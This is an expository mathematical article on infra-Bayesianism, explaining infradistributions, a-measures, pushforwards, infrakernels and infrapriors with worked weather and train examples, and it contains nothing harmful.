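# Composing infradistributions: pushforwards, infrakernels, semidirect products and the monad behind them

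## Infradistributions, Markov kernels and the notation used here

An infradistribution generalises a probability distribution to an agent that can put probabilities on only some of what it does not know. A probability distribution gives the average of a payoff, whereas an infradistribution gives the lowest average consistent with what the agent knows. Infradistributions can be combined much as probability distributions can. For example, an agent can combine a belief about the weather with a rule for how the trains depend on the weather to get a belief about the trains. The operations for combining them take their names from probability theory (pushforward, product, semidirect product). They also raise the question of whether infradistributions form a monad, the structure that category theorists and computer scientists use to describe sequences of uncertain steps.

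Infradistributions belong to infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor. Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute when Filan (2021) interviewed her about the theory. According to *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Vanessa), Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, and Appel wrote them up and fleshed out the proofs. LessWrong's *infra bayesianism* index dates the post to 26 August 2020.

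Kosoy and Appel set out to address a weakness of Bayesian learning. A Bayesian agent starts from a class of hypotheses with a probability on each, and the standard guarantees hold only if the true environment is in the class. The real world contains the agent and is more complicated than anything the agent can compute, so the class will not contain it. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) gives an example of what can then go wrong. An agent assumes that it is watching tosses of a coin with a fixed unknown bias, but the sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the agent puts a probability of roughly 2/3 on the side that will not appear in the next run, and because the runs keep doubling, the error persists. Kosoy and Appel instead let a hypothesis state only some property of the environment,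 such as "every other bit is a 0", and leave the rest open.

Such an agent needs rules of composition because environments unfold in steps. A description of an environment usually states what can happen next, given what has happened so far, while the agent's payoff depends on the whole history. With ordinary probabilities, multiplying along each path gives the probability of each history. When part of the uncertainty has no probabilities, it has to be settled again at every step, possibly depending on everything that came before. For example, if each day of a week is either dry or wet, with two candidate probabilities of rain, the tree of possible weeks has 127 points at which one of the two candidates has to apply. That gives 2^127 ways of settling the week, which is too many to list. Rules of composition replace the list with a calculation that handles one step at a time.

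### Probability distributions and Markov kernels

Let X be the set {dry, wet} and let μ be a probability distribution over X, with μ(wet) = 0.3. A payoff function f assigns a number to each point of X, and μ(f) is its expected value under μ. If an outdoor market earns f(dry) = 10 and f(wet) = 4, then μ(f) = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. On an infinite space, an integral replaces the sum. ΔX denotes the set of all probability distributions over X.

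A Markov kernel from X to Y is a map k that sends each point x of X to a probability distribution k(x) over Y. For example, let X be {dry, wet} and Y be {on time, late}, and suppose a train is late with probability 0.1 in dry weather and 0.4 in wet weather. The kernel then consists of two distributions over Y, k(dry) and k(wet). An ordinary function from X to Y is the special case in which every k(x) puts probability 1 on a single point.

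The pushforward of μ through k, written k∗μ, is the distribution over Y that results from drawing x from μ and then y from k(x). Here the train is late with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19. A traveller who earns 1 if the train is on time and 0 if it is late therefore expects to earn 0.81.

There is a second route to the same number, and it matters more for what follows. Call the traveller's payoff u and work backwards. In dry weather the expected payoff is k(dry)(u) = 0.9, and in wet weather it is k(wet)(u) = 0.6. These two numbers form a payoff function on the weather, and its expectation under μ is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. In general

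(k∗μ)(u) = μ(x ↦ k(x)(u)),

where "x ↦ …" means "the function that sends x to …". The right-hand side uses only expectations of payoffs and never the probability of a single outcome. It still makes sense, then, when worst-case expectations replace ordinary ones, and infrakernels, the counterpart of Markov kernels, rely on this.

### Uncertainty without probabilities

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which we can measure with probabilities, from uncertainty, which we cannot. The usual illustration of what people now call Knightian uncertainty is an urn with 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. An observer who learns that at most 25 of the balls are red knows that the chance of drawing red is between 0 and 0.25, but still has no probabilities over the values in that range.

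As a running example, suppose one weather service puts the chance of rain at 0.2 and another puts it at 0.5. An agent that trusts them equally can average the two and use 0.35, which makes the market's expected earnings 7.9. An agent with no grounds for weighting one service against the other keeps both forecasts. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner. It distinguishes a classical mixture, which averages hypotheses with weights, from a Knightian mixture, which takes their union and uses the worst case among them.

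An agent that thinks both 0.2 and 0.5 possible, and has no view on which is likelier, should also admit every mixture of the two. So its belief is the set of all distributions with P(wet) between 0.2 and 0.5. Call the corresponding worst-case expectation h. If p is the chance of rain, the market expects 10(1 − p) + 4p = 10 − 6p, which is 8.8 at p = 0.2 and 7 at p = 0.5. The lowest value is 7, so h(f) = 7. For an arbitrary payoff the recipe is

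h(f) = min( 0.8 f(dry) + 0.2 f(wet), 0.5 f(dry) + 0.5 f(wet) ),

because the expectation is linear in p and must reach its minimum at one end of the interval.

We can think of p as chosen by an adversary who has seen the payoff function and wants the agent to do badly. Kosoy and Appel call this adversary Murphy. For the market, Murphy picks 0.5. For an umbrella stall that earns g(dry) = 2 and g(wet) = 8, the expectation is 2 + 6p, so Murphy picks 0.2 and h(g) = 3.2. Someone who owns both businesses earns 12 in any weather, so h(f + g) = 12, although h(f) + h(g) is only 10.2. The sum is lower because Murphy has to pick one p for the combined business, and no single p is worst for both halves. Ordinary expectations always add up, but the worst-case expectations of two payoffs can sum to less than the worst-case expectation of their total.

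The adversary is a device for computing a lower bound. As Diffractor and Vanessa point out, an agent that faces no opponent will do better than the value it has computed. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example in which there is an opponent. Omega, an excellent predictor, asks one of two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of a yes. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no influence on the truth, calculates an expected gain of five cents and bets. But Bob is right about both questions only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he will get wrong. His real expectation is therefore 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 × 1, a loss of 47.5 cents per round. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, attaches no probabilities to how Omega chooses. Every bet then has a negative worst case and refusing has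 a worst case of zero, so Ingrid refuses.

### A-measures and the set form

Sets of probability distributions are enough for a single decision, but not once the agent observes something and has to decide again. Diffractor and Vanessa show why with an example in which an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". In the environment COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 on tails whatever it says, while on heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty between the two environments.

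Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so 0.5 at worst. Naming the side that came up is worth 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so 0.25 at worst. Before the toss, the agent therefore prefers to say "tails" even if the coin shows heads. If the coin then shows heads, and the agent conditions each environment on that fact and forgets the rest, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer prefers "tails".

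The repair is to record the value of the branch that didn't happen. The agent planned to say "tails" if the coin landed tails, which contributed 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. The heads branch, which did happen, keeps its original weight of 0.5. Saying "heads" now has a value of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" has a value of 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as before the toss.

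An a-measure combines those two pieces of information in a pair (m, b), where m is a measure (a distribution whose total weight need not be 1) and b ≥ 0 is a guaranteed payoff. Its value on a payoff function f is m(f) + b. One can also write m as λμ, where λ ≥ 0 is a scale and μ is a probability distribution. In the coin example, λ is 0.5 in both environments, and b is 0.5 in one and 0.25 in the other.

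In its set form, an infradistribution over a space X is a set H of a-measures with five properties:

- H is convex: it contains every mixture of its members.
- H is closed: it contains its limit points.
- H is upper-complete: if (m, b) is in H, so is (m, b′) for every b′ > b.
- The measures m that occur in H all lie in one compact set of measures.
- H is normalised: some member has b = 0, some member has λ + b = 1, and no member has λ + b below 1.

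The worst-case expectation of f is then

h(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) in H }.

Upper-completeness adds a-measures that are strictly better for the agent. An adversary never chooses them, so they leave every expectation unchanged, but including them ensures that two sets with the same expectations are the same set. Only the minimal points can affect an expectation. These are the points (m, b) in H whose b cannot be lowered without leaving H. Aryal and colleagues therefore keep their program finite by storing only the minimal points that are not mixtures of others. For the weather belief, the program stores two a-measures, the distributions with P(wet) = 0.2 and P(wet) = 0.5, each with b = 0.

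### The functional form

One can also describe an infradistribution by its expectations alone, without using the set. It is then a map h that takes each bounded continuous payoff function on X to a real number and satisfies the following conditions.

- Monotone: if f′ ≥ f at every point, then h(f′) ≥ h(f).
- Concave: h(pf + (1 − p)f′) ≥ p h(f) + (1 − p) h(f′) for p between 0 and 1.
- Normalised: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for constant payoffs.
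- Lipschitz: there is a constant L such that h(f) and h(f′) differ by at most L times the largest gap between f and f′.
- Nearly determined by a compact set: for every ε > 0 there is a compact subset of X such that, whenever f and f′ agree on it, h(f) and h(f′) differ by at most ε times the largest gap between f and f′.

As in the example of the market and the umbrella stall, concavity means that mixing two payoffs never hurts the agent, because the adversary has to answer the mixture with a single choice. An ordinary expectation meets all five conditions, the second with equality. The last condition holds automatically on a finite space, but on the real line it excludes complete ignorance. If h(f) were the infimum of f over all real numbers, changing f only far outside any bounded interval could change h(f) by the full amount. Probability distributions on the line satisfy the condition because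 all but an arbitrarily small part of their weight lies in some bounded interval, and the condition extends this requirement to Knightian uncertainty.

The two forms are equivalent. Every set H of the kind described yields such an h through the infimum above, every such h comes from exactly one such H, and one recovers it as the set of all a-measures that never undercut h:

H = { (m, b) : m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f }.

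Kosoy and Appel call this LF-duality, after the Legendre–Fenchel transform of convex analysis. We can check it on the weather belief, where the distribution with P(wet) = 0.6 should not belong. For a payoff of t in dry weather and 0 in wet, its expectation is 0.4t, while h gives 0.5t. The shortfall of 0.1t grows without limit as t grows, so no guaranteed payoff b can make up for it, and the distribution is excluded.

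The correspondence for sets of plain probability distributions predates infradistributions. In *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, Halpern and Pucella note that different sets can have the same lower expectation, but that closed convex sets and lower expectations match one to one. They connect this with the "coherent lower previsions" of Peter Walley's work on imprecise probability. Kosoy and Appel added the guaranteed payoff and the free scale.

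Both forms are useful because it is usually easier to define an operation and prove things about it using h, and easier to see from H what the adversary is allowed to do.

### Named properties

Several special kinds of infradistribution recur, and their minimal points (λμ, b) tell them apart.

| Name | Minimal points | Effect on h |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | all have b = 0 | h(af) = a h(f) for a ≥ 0 |
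| Cohomogeneous | all have λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 |
| 1-Lipschitz | all have λ ≤ 1 | the Lipschitz constant L can be 1 |
| C-additive | all have λ = 1 | h(c) = c for every constant c |
| Crisp | all have λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a h(f) for a ≥ 0 |
| Sharp | exactly the probability distributions on some compact subset C of X, with b = 0 | h(f) is the minimum of f over C |

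Crisp infradistributions are compact convex sets of ordinary probability distributions, and the weather belief is one of them. More recent introductions to the theory call them credal sets, and often use the maximum loss where the older posts use the minimum payoff. Any two of homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive together imply crisp, as the middle column shows. In the sharp belief about the weather, the adversary picks dry or wet, so h(f) is the smaller of f(dry) and f(wet).

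A C-additive belief that is not crisp works like a set with soft edges. Suppose the agent takes the second weather service less seriously and attaches a guaranteed payoff of b = 0.3 to its forecast. The market is now worth the smaller of 8.8 and 7 + 0.3, which is 7.3. The agent can count on at least 7.3 if the true chance of rain is 0.2, and at least 7.3 − 0.3 = 7 if it is 0.5. The guarantee falls by b as the truth moves towards distributions the agent considers less credible, whereas under a crisp belief it is the same everywhere inside the set and there is none outside it.

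### From payoffs in [0,1] to Polish spaces

Kosoy and Appel's first version of the theory, in August 2020, allowed only payoffs between 0 and 1 and only compact metric spaces. They later extended it to bounded continuous payoffs of any size and to Polish spaces, and the definitions above use this later version. A Polish space has a complete metric (one in which every Cauchy sequence converges) and a countable set of points that comes arbitrarily close to every point. Finite sets, the natural numbers and the real line are all Polish, and so is any countable product of Polish spaces, which covers infinite histories of observations. The space of infradistributions over a Polish space X, written □X, can itself be made a Polish space. This allows infradistributions over infradistributions, which a monad needs a rule for flattening into infradistributions over X.

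The wider range of payoffs also matters for composition because it makes the condition h(c) = c stronger. Consider a belief about the weather with two extreme minimal points, both with b = 0. One is the distribution with weights 0.8 on dry and 0.2 on wet. The other is a measure with weight 0.6 on each, so its scale λ is 1.2. This belief satisfies h(c) = min(c, 1.2c) = c for any constant c between 0 and 1, but adding a constant to another payoff can change the value by a different amount. A payoff of 0.5 in dry weather and 0 in wet has the value 0.3, and adding 0.5 in both cases raises the value to 0.9 instead of 0.8. The condition also fails for negative constants, since h(−1) = −1.2. Requiring h(c) = c for every real c forces every minimal point to have λ = 1, and adding c to any payoff then raises its value by exactly c. Composition often relies on this property. If a second step is C-additive,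 it leaves payoffs that depend only on the first step unchanged, so adding the second step does not alter the belief about the first.

The change had drawbacks. An agent whose payoffs always lie between 0 and 1 doesn't need the values of h on functions that go outside that range, and the normalisation h(1) = 1 looks more arbitrary when payoffs have no natural maximum. The theory also needs the extra condition about compact sets when spaces aren't compact. Appel spent a month trying to get the same good behaviour from payoffs in [0,1] before giving up.

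## Pushforwards and infrakernels

The simplest way to get a new belief from an old one is to relabel its outcomes. Suppose the weather can be dry, drizzly or stormy, and a cricket match goes ahead unless there is a storm. A belief about the weather then determines a belief about the match. For ordinary measures, nLab's *pushforward measure* defines the measure of a set of outputs as the measure of its preimage, the set of all inputs that map into it. The probability of a cancelled match is therefore the probability of a storm.

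An infradistribution may have no single probability for a storm, so its pushforward uses payoffs instead. Let g be a continuous map from X to Y and let h be an infradistribution over X. The pushforward g∗(h) is the infradistribution over Y with

g∗(h)(f) = h(f∘g),

where f∘g is the payoff on X that results from applying g first and then f. For example, a kiosk at the ground earns 10 if the match goes ahead and 0 if not. Composing with g turns this into a payoff on the weather: 10 if dry, 10 in drizzle and 0 in a storm. Suppose one forecast gives these three kinds of weather the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a second gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The kiosk expects 8 under the first forecast and 7 under the second, so an agent that cannot choose between the forecasts values the kiosk at 7.

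In set form, the pushforward moves each measure along g and leaves the guaranteed payoff alone:

g∗(H) = { (g∗m, b) : (m, b) in H }.

The two forecasts become two distributions over the match, with cancellation probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. Moving a measure along g preserves its total weight, and therefore the scale λ. The pushforward of a crisp belief is therefore crisp, and the homogeneous, cohomogeneous, 1-Lipschitz and C-additive properties also carry over. Sharp beliefs stay sharp because a continuous map sends a compact set to a compact set, and the adversary now picks the worst point of the image.

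Merging outcomes can remove Knightian uncertainty. If the second forecast had been 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, the two forecasts would disagree about drizzle but agree about storms, so the pushforward would be an ordinary probability distribution with a 0.2 chance of cancellation. Relatedly, pushing forward a probability distribution never increases its entropy (nLab). Kosoy and Appel proved the same for infradistributions over finite sets, where the entropy of a crisp belief is the largest entropy of any distribution in it.

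Pushing forward in two stages gives the same result as pushing forward once along the combined map. If j is a continuous map from Y to Z, then for every payoff f on Z

j∗(g∗(h))(f) = g∗(h)(f∘j) = h(f∘j∘g) = (j∘g)∗(h)(f).

Pushing h forward along the identity map leaves h unchanged. Category theorists call a construction with these two properties a functor, and every monad must be a functor.

### Pushing a belief through a kernel

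A map assigns one output to each input, a Markov kernel assigns a probability distribution, and an infrakernel assigns an infradistribution. Suppose the railway in the earlier train example now publishes only ranges for the probability of lateness, 0.1 to 0.3 in dry weather and 0.4 to 0.8 in wet weather. Let K(dry) and K(wet) be the crisp beliefs that these ranges describe.

The pushforward through K copies the formula for Markov kernels, with worst-case expectations in place of ordinary ones:

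K∗(h)(f) = h( x ↦ K(x)(f) ).

The traveller's payoff u is 1 if the train is on time and 0 if it is late. In dry weather the worst-case chance of lateness is 0.3, so K(dry)(u) = 0.7. In wet weather it is 0.8, so K(wet)(u) = 0.2. These two numbers form a payoff on the weather. Under the belief h, the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5. The expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 if the chance of rain is 0.2, and 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45 if it is 0.5. The traveller's value is the lower of these, 0.45.

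The adversary first picks the chance of rain, knowing what each kind of weather will be worth after its second choice. Once the weather is known, it picks the chance of lateness from the range for that weather.

For a taxi driver who earns 1 when the train is late, the worst cases are instead probabilities of lateness of 0.1 in dry weather and 0.4 in wet weather. The value is the smaller of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, so it is 0.16. Together, the two values describe the whole pushforward, which is the crisp belief that the probability of lateness is between 0.16 and 0.55.

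The set form gives the same range directly. It is

K∗(H) = ⋃ ( E_{x∼m} K(x) + (0, b) ), with the union taken over all (m, b) in H.

E_{x∼m} K(x) is the set of all a-measures obtained by picking one a-measure from each K(x) and adding them up with the weights that m gives to the inputs. If the chance of rain is p, the probability of lateness can be anything from 0.1 + 0.3p to 0.3 + 0.5p. As p runs from 0.2 to 0.5, these intervals cover everything from 0.16 to 0.55. In general one also has to take the convex hull, closure and upper completion of the union, none of which changes any expectation.

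The set form also shows how guaranteed payoffs add up. If the agent attaches a guaranteed payoff of 0.1 to the forecast with a 0.5 chance of rain, that amount is added whatever happens next, so the traveller's value rises from 0.45 to 0.55. If the agent instead attaches the 0.1 to the 0.8 chance of lateness in wet weather, K(wet)(u) rises to 0.3, but this counts only when it rains, so the traveller's value rises to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50.

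If every K(x) is certainty about a single point g(x), then K(x)(f) = f(g(x)), and the formula becomes the pushforward along g. If every K(x) is an ordinary distribution k(x), the set form reduces to { (k∗m, b) : (m, b) in H }. For example, with the original train probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the same weather belief gives a probability of lateness between 0.16 and 0.25.

A crisp belief pushed through a kernel with crisp outputs is crisp, and the other named properties carry over in the same way. The exception is pushing a sharp belief through a Markov kernel, because the kernel's outputs need not be sharp. If the agent knows only that the weather is dry or wet, the original train kernel gives a probability of lateness between 0.1 and 0.4. The result is not sharp, because a sharp belief about the train would either make the outcome certain or allow every probability from 0 to 1.

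### The three conditions on an infrakernel

When X is finite, any assignment of infradistributions to its points works. On an infinite space, the function x ↦ K(x)(f) may be unbounded or discontinuous, in which case h is not defined on it. Even when h is defined on it, the result may not be an infradistribution. Kosoy and Appel therefore define an infrakernel from X to Y as a map K from X to □Y satisfying three conditions. As before, the gap between two payoffs f and f′ is the largest difference between them at any point.

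- Shared Lipschitz bound: there is one constant L such that, for every x, K(x)(f) and K(x)(f′) differ by at most L times the gap between f and f′.
- Pointwise convergence: if the inputs xₙ converge to x, then K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) for every payoff f.
- Shared compact almost-supports: for every compact set C of inputs and every ε > 0, there is one compact set D of outputs such that, for every x in C and all payoffs f and f′ that agree on D, K(x)(f) and K(x)(f′) differ by at most ε times the gap between f and f′.

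The Lipschitz bound keeps the values finite. With a shared bound L, a payoff of size at most r becomes a function of x of size at most Lr. Without a shared bound, this can fail. Suppose the inputs are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and there is only one possible output. Let K(n) contain every scale λ from 1 to n, with no guaranteed payoff. A gain of 1 is worth 1 under every K(n), because the adversary chooses the scale 1. A loss of 1 is worth −n, because the adversary chooses the scale n. Each K(n) is a legitimate infradistribution, and the other two conditions hold. But the function n ↦ K(n)(−1) has no lower bound, so a belief h about n does not assign it a value.

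Pointwise convergence makes that function continuous. Without this condition, the function can jump. For example, suppose the input is rainfall in millimetres, and the probability of being late ranges from 0.1 to 0.3 up to 10 mm and from 0.4 to 0.8 above it. The traveller's worst-case value then drops from 0.7 to 0.2 at the threshold, so an infradistribution over rainfall can't assign a value to this function, because it assigns values only to continuous payoffs. An ordinary probability distribution can handle such jumps. Kosoy and Appel considered extending h to all bounded measurable payoffs, but the set form would then have to include measures that add up correctly over finitely many disjoint pieces but not over infinitely many. They expected those measures to cause trouble throughout the theory, so they kept to continuous payoffs.

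The third condition ensures that the pushforward is nearly determined by a compact set, as the definition of an infradistribution requires. An example that meets the first two conditions and fails the third has to be a little contrived. Let the inputs be 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and let the outputs be the natural numbers. At input 0 the output is certainly 0. At input 1/n the adversary can choose output 0 with no guaranteed payoff, or output n with a guaranteed payoff of n:

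K(1/n)(f) = min( f(0), f(n) + n ).

Every scale is 1, so the Lipschitz bound holds. For any fixed bounded payoff f, the adversary stops choosing output n once n is large enough, so K(1/n)(f) converges to f(0) as the input approaches 0. The payoff that is 0 everywhere has value 0 under K(1/n), and the payoff that is −2n at output n and 0 elsewhere has value −n, so the values differ by half as much as the payoffs do. For any finite set of outputs, some K(1/n) depends this strongly on an output outside the set. If an agent knows nothing about the input, the set for its pushforward contains, for every n, the point mass on output n paired with b = n. No compact set of measures contains all of these point masses, so the pushforward is not an infradistribution as Kosoy and Appel define it.

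When all three conditions hold, the pushforward meets the compactness requirement. The proof is short, and is a simpler version of one in *LBIT Proofs 3*, a proof appendix to Kosoy and Appel's extended theory. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of h and M the shared bound for K. Let C be a compact set of inputs that determines h up to ε, and let D be a compact set of outputs that determines K(x) up to ε for every x in C. Let f and f′ be two payoffs that agree on D, and let d be the gap between them.

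The functions x ↦ K(x)(f) and x ↦ K(x)(f′) differ by at most εd on C, because D nearly determines the kernel there, and by at most Md elsewhere. The difference on C can change the value under h by at most L × εd, and the difference outside C can change it by at most ε × Md. So K∗(h)(f) and K∗(h)(f′) differ by at most ε(L + M)d, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, D satisfies the definition. A similar estimate shows that the Lipschitz constant of K∗(h) is at most LM. *LBIT Proofs 3* uses the third condition again for joint beliefs, where the payoff depends on both the input and the output and changes as the input converges.

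For a Markov kernel k, the only one of the three conditions to check is that x ↦ k(x)(f) is continuous for every bounded continuous f, which probabilists call Feller continuity. The Lipschitz bound holds because the scale is always 1, and the shared compact sets follow from pointwise convergence.

### Infrakernels as continuous maps

Since □Y is itself a space, one can ask whether the three conditions just say that K is a continuous map into it. That depends on when two infradistributions count as close. Kosoy and Appel first used the distance

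d(h, h′) = sup |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖),

where the supremum runs over bounded Lipschitz payoffs, Li(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f and ‖f‖ is the largest absolute value of f. Two beliefs are close if they nearly agree on all payoffs that are neither large nor steep. Up to a constant factor, this is also the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of a-measures, which measures how far a point of one set can be from the other set.

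With this distance, infrakernels are almost the same as bounded continuous maps from X to □Y. *LBIT Proofs 7* proves in Proposition 48 that a map K is bounded and continuous exactly when it is an infrakernel and the infradistributions K(x) are b-uniform over each compact set of inputs. A collection of infradistributions is b-uniform if, for every ε > 0, there is a single cutoff for the guaranteed payoff b such that deleting every a-measure with b above the cutoff, and rebuilding an infradistribution from the rest, moves each member of the collection by at most ε.

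One half of the proof starts from a bounded continuous K. If the a-measures in the K(x) had arbitrarily large scales, then for every λ some K(x) would contain an (m, b) with b ≥ 1 and scale at least λ. That K(x) would give the constant payoff −b a value of at most −λb + b. Dividing by the payoff's size b puts K(x) at a distance of at least λ − 1 from the functional that is always zero, which contradicts boundedness. The K(x) therefore share a Lipschitz bound. Because K is continuous, it also sends each compact set of inputs to a compact set of infradistributions. *LBIT Proofs 7* relies on an earlier result that every compact set of infradistributions has shared almost-supports and is b-uniform. Pointwise convergence holds because infradistributions that converge in this distance also converge on each payoff.

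Conversely, suppose K is an infrakernel that satisfies the extra condition, and let xₙ converge to x. The Lipschitz bound, the shared almost-supports and b-uniformity together imply that the beliefs K(xₙ) lie in a compact set, so every subsequence has a convergent subsequence. By pointwise convergence, the limit of each convergent subsequence agrees with K(x) on every payoff, so it equals K(x). The whole sequence therefore converges to K(x).

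A variant of the example with output n shows why b-uniformity was necessary. Keep the inputs 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but let the only outputs be "on time" and "late". At input 0 the train is certainly on time, and at input 1/n

K(1/n)(f) = min( f(on time), f(late) + n ).

A set of two outputs is compact, so this K meets all three conditions and is an infrakernel. But a payoff f of 0 for being on time and −t for being late, with t > n, has value 0 at input 0 and n − t at input 1/n. These values differ by t − n. The two outputs are at distance 1, so Li(f) and ‖f‖ are both t, and dividing the difference by t gives 1 − n/t, which approaches 1 as t grows. Every K(1/n) is therefore at distance 1 from K(0), and K is not continuous. The beliefs are not b-uniform either, since K(1/n) needs guaranteed payoffs up to n and no single cutoff works for all n.

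Appel later replaced this part of the theory after concluding that some of its results were wrong and others concerned the wrong topology. The problems arose because the earlier work treated payoffs as converging only if they converge at the same rate everywhere. Appel instead used strict convergence, in which payoffs share an overall bound and converge uniformly on each compact set. This is exactly the kind of convergence that makes μₙ(fₙ) converge to μ(f) whenever the distributions μₙ converge to μ.

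The proof that every suitable functional corresponds to a set of a-measures had a gap because it used the wrong topology. Appel's counterexample is a functional on payoffs over the natural numbers that takes the limit inferior of f(n), roughly the lowest level to which the payoff keeps returning as n grows. It is monotone, concave and 1-Lipschitz, and it sends 0 to 0. No set of a-measures produces it, because it gives the value 1 to every payoff that is 0 up to some n and 1 beyond, although as n grows these payoffs decrease to the constant payoff 0, whose value is 0. Infrakernels are unaffected because the definition of an infradistribution already requires that a compact set nearly determine h, which excludes the limit inferior. Appel's repaired theorem shows that functionals meeting this requirement do have a set form.

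Two other corrections do change what counts as an infrakernel. The first weakens the almost-support condition by letting the compact set depend on the size of the payoffs. For every ε and r, there must be a compact set such that any two payoffs of size at most r that agree on it have values within ε of each other. The second replaces ‖f‖ with ‖f‖² in the denominator of the distance, which gives large payoffs less influence. Appel proved that with both changes, and for payoffs of any size, infrakernels are exactly the bounded continuous maps, without requiring b-uniformity. The revised definition also limits every belief's Lipschitz constant to at most 1, so the first of the original three conditions no longer needs to be stated separately.

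With the corrections, both contrived kernels become infrakernels. In the train version, if the payoff for being on time exceeds the payoff for being late by G, the values at inputs 0 and 1/n differ by at most G − n. Such a payoff has size at least G/2, so the new distance is at most 4(G − n)/G², which never exceeds 1/n. The beliefs K(1/n) therefore converge to K(0), and K is continuous. The version with natural numbers as outputs qualifies because payoffs of size at most r depend only on outputs up to about 2r. Proposition 48 thus describes continuity for a distance that the theory no longer uses, but the pushforward formula and the requirement of pointwise convergence are unchanged.

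Less is known when payoffs are restricted to [0,1]. When X is compact, the space of beliefs over X is again a compact Polish space. For other Polish spaces, Appel could not determine whether the space of beliefs is Polish, except when the beliefs are cohomogeneous.

### Kernels with jumps

Kosoy and Appel also use a broader definition of infrakernel that works for payoffs in [0,1] as well as for payoffs of any size. It keeps the shared almost-supports and sets the Lipschitz bound to 1, but changes the rest:

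- Lower semicontinuity: if xₙ converges to x, the limit inferior of K(xₙ)(f) is at least K(x)(f).
- Constants do not decrease: K(x)(c) ≥ c for every constant payoff c.
- For payoffs in [0,1] only, K(x)(1) = 1.

Lower semicontinuity lets the value drop suddenly at the limit, but not rise. The adversary may gain options at x that were not available nearby, but must keep any that were available arbitrarily close to x. The rainfall threshold can satisfy this condition. Below 10 mm the chance of lateness is between 0.1 and 0.3, and above 10 mm it is between 0.4 and 0.8. At exactly 10 mm, K(10) must include everything from 0.1 to 0.8, which covers both ranges and the mixtures between them. The traveller's value is then 0.7 below the threshold and 0.2 at and above it, while the taxi driver's is 0.1 at and below the threshold and 0.4 above it. Both functions are lower semicontinuous. If K(10) were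 just the range for lighter rain, the traveller's value would be 0.7 at the threshold and 0.2 immediately above it, which violates lower semicontinuity.

A belief h about the rainfall can still value such functions. Every bounded lower semicontinuous function on a Polish space is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous functions, and h can assign it the limit of the values it gives to those continuous functions. That limit is the same for every such sequence, because h depends almost entirely on a compact set, where each sequence eventually exceeds any given term of another, up to an arbitrarily small error. For payoffs of any size, Appel proved that if K has the shared almost-supports, lower semicontinuity is equivalent to a condition on the sets: whenever xₙ converges to x and a-measures from K(xₙ) converge, their limit belongs to K(x).

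The condition on constants replaces the normalisation h(0) = 0, so the outputs of such a kernel need not be infradistributions in the strict sense. For example, suppose a process stops with probability 0.5, giving the agent the maximum payoff of 1, and otherwise continues according to a distribution μ. Then K(x)(f) = 0.5 μ(f) + 0.5, so K(x)(0) = 0.5 rather than 0. A constant c becomes 0.5c + 0.5, which is at least c when c is at most 1, and K(x)(1) = 1. The condition on constants ensures that adding another step never lowers the value of a payoff that earlier steps have settled, which helps when there are infinitely many steps.

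### Mixtures, infrapriors and unions

When a Bayesian agent averages over its hypotheses, it pushes its prior through a kernel whose inputs are the hypotheses. Number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, let K(n) be the infradistribution that hypothesis n describes, and let ζ be an ordinary probability distribution over the numbers. Then

K∗(ζ)(f) = Σ ζ(n) K(n)(f),

which is the rule by which Kosoy and Appel mix infradistributions into a prior. In set form, the mixture consists of all the averages that result from picking one a-measure from each hypothesis and weighting the picks by ζ.

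The lateness kernel is an example if "dry" and "wet" stand for two hypotheses about the railway. If "wet" has probability 0.3, the traveller's value is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.55. The chance of lateness is between 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.19 and 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45. Knightian uncertainty remains within each hypothesis, but not about how to weight them.

If the agent is also unsure of the weights, a crisp infradistribution over the hypotheses can replace ζ. Kosoy and Appel call the result an infraprior. The adversary first picks the prior from a set of candidates, then resolves any uncertainty left within each hypothesis. The traveller's 0.45 came from this calculation, with the second hypothesis allowed any probability between 0.2 and 0.5.

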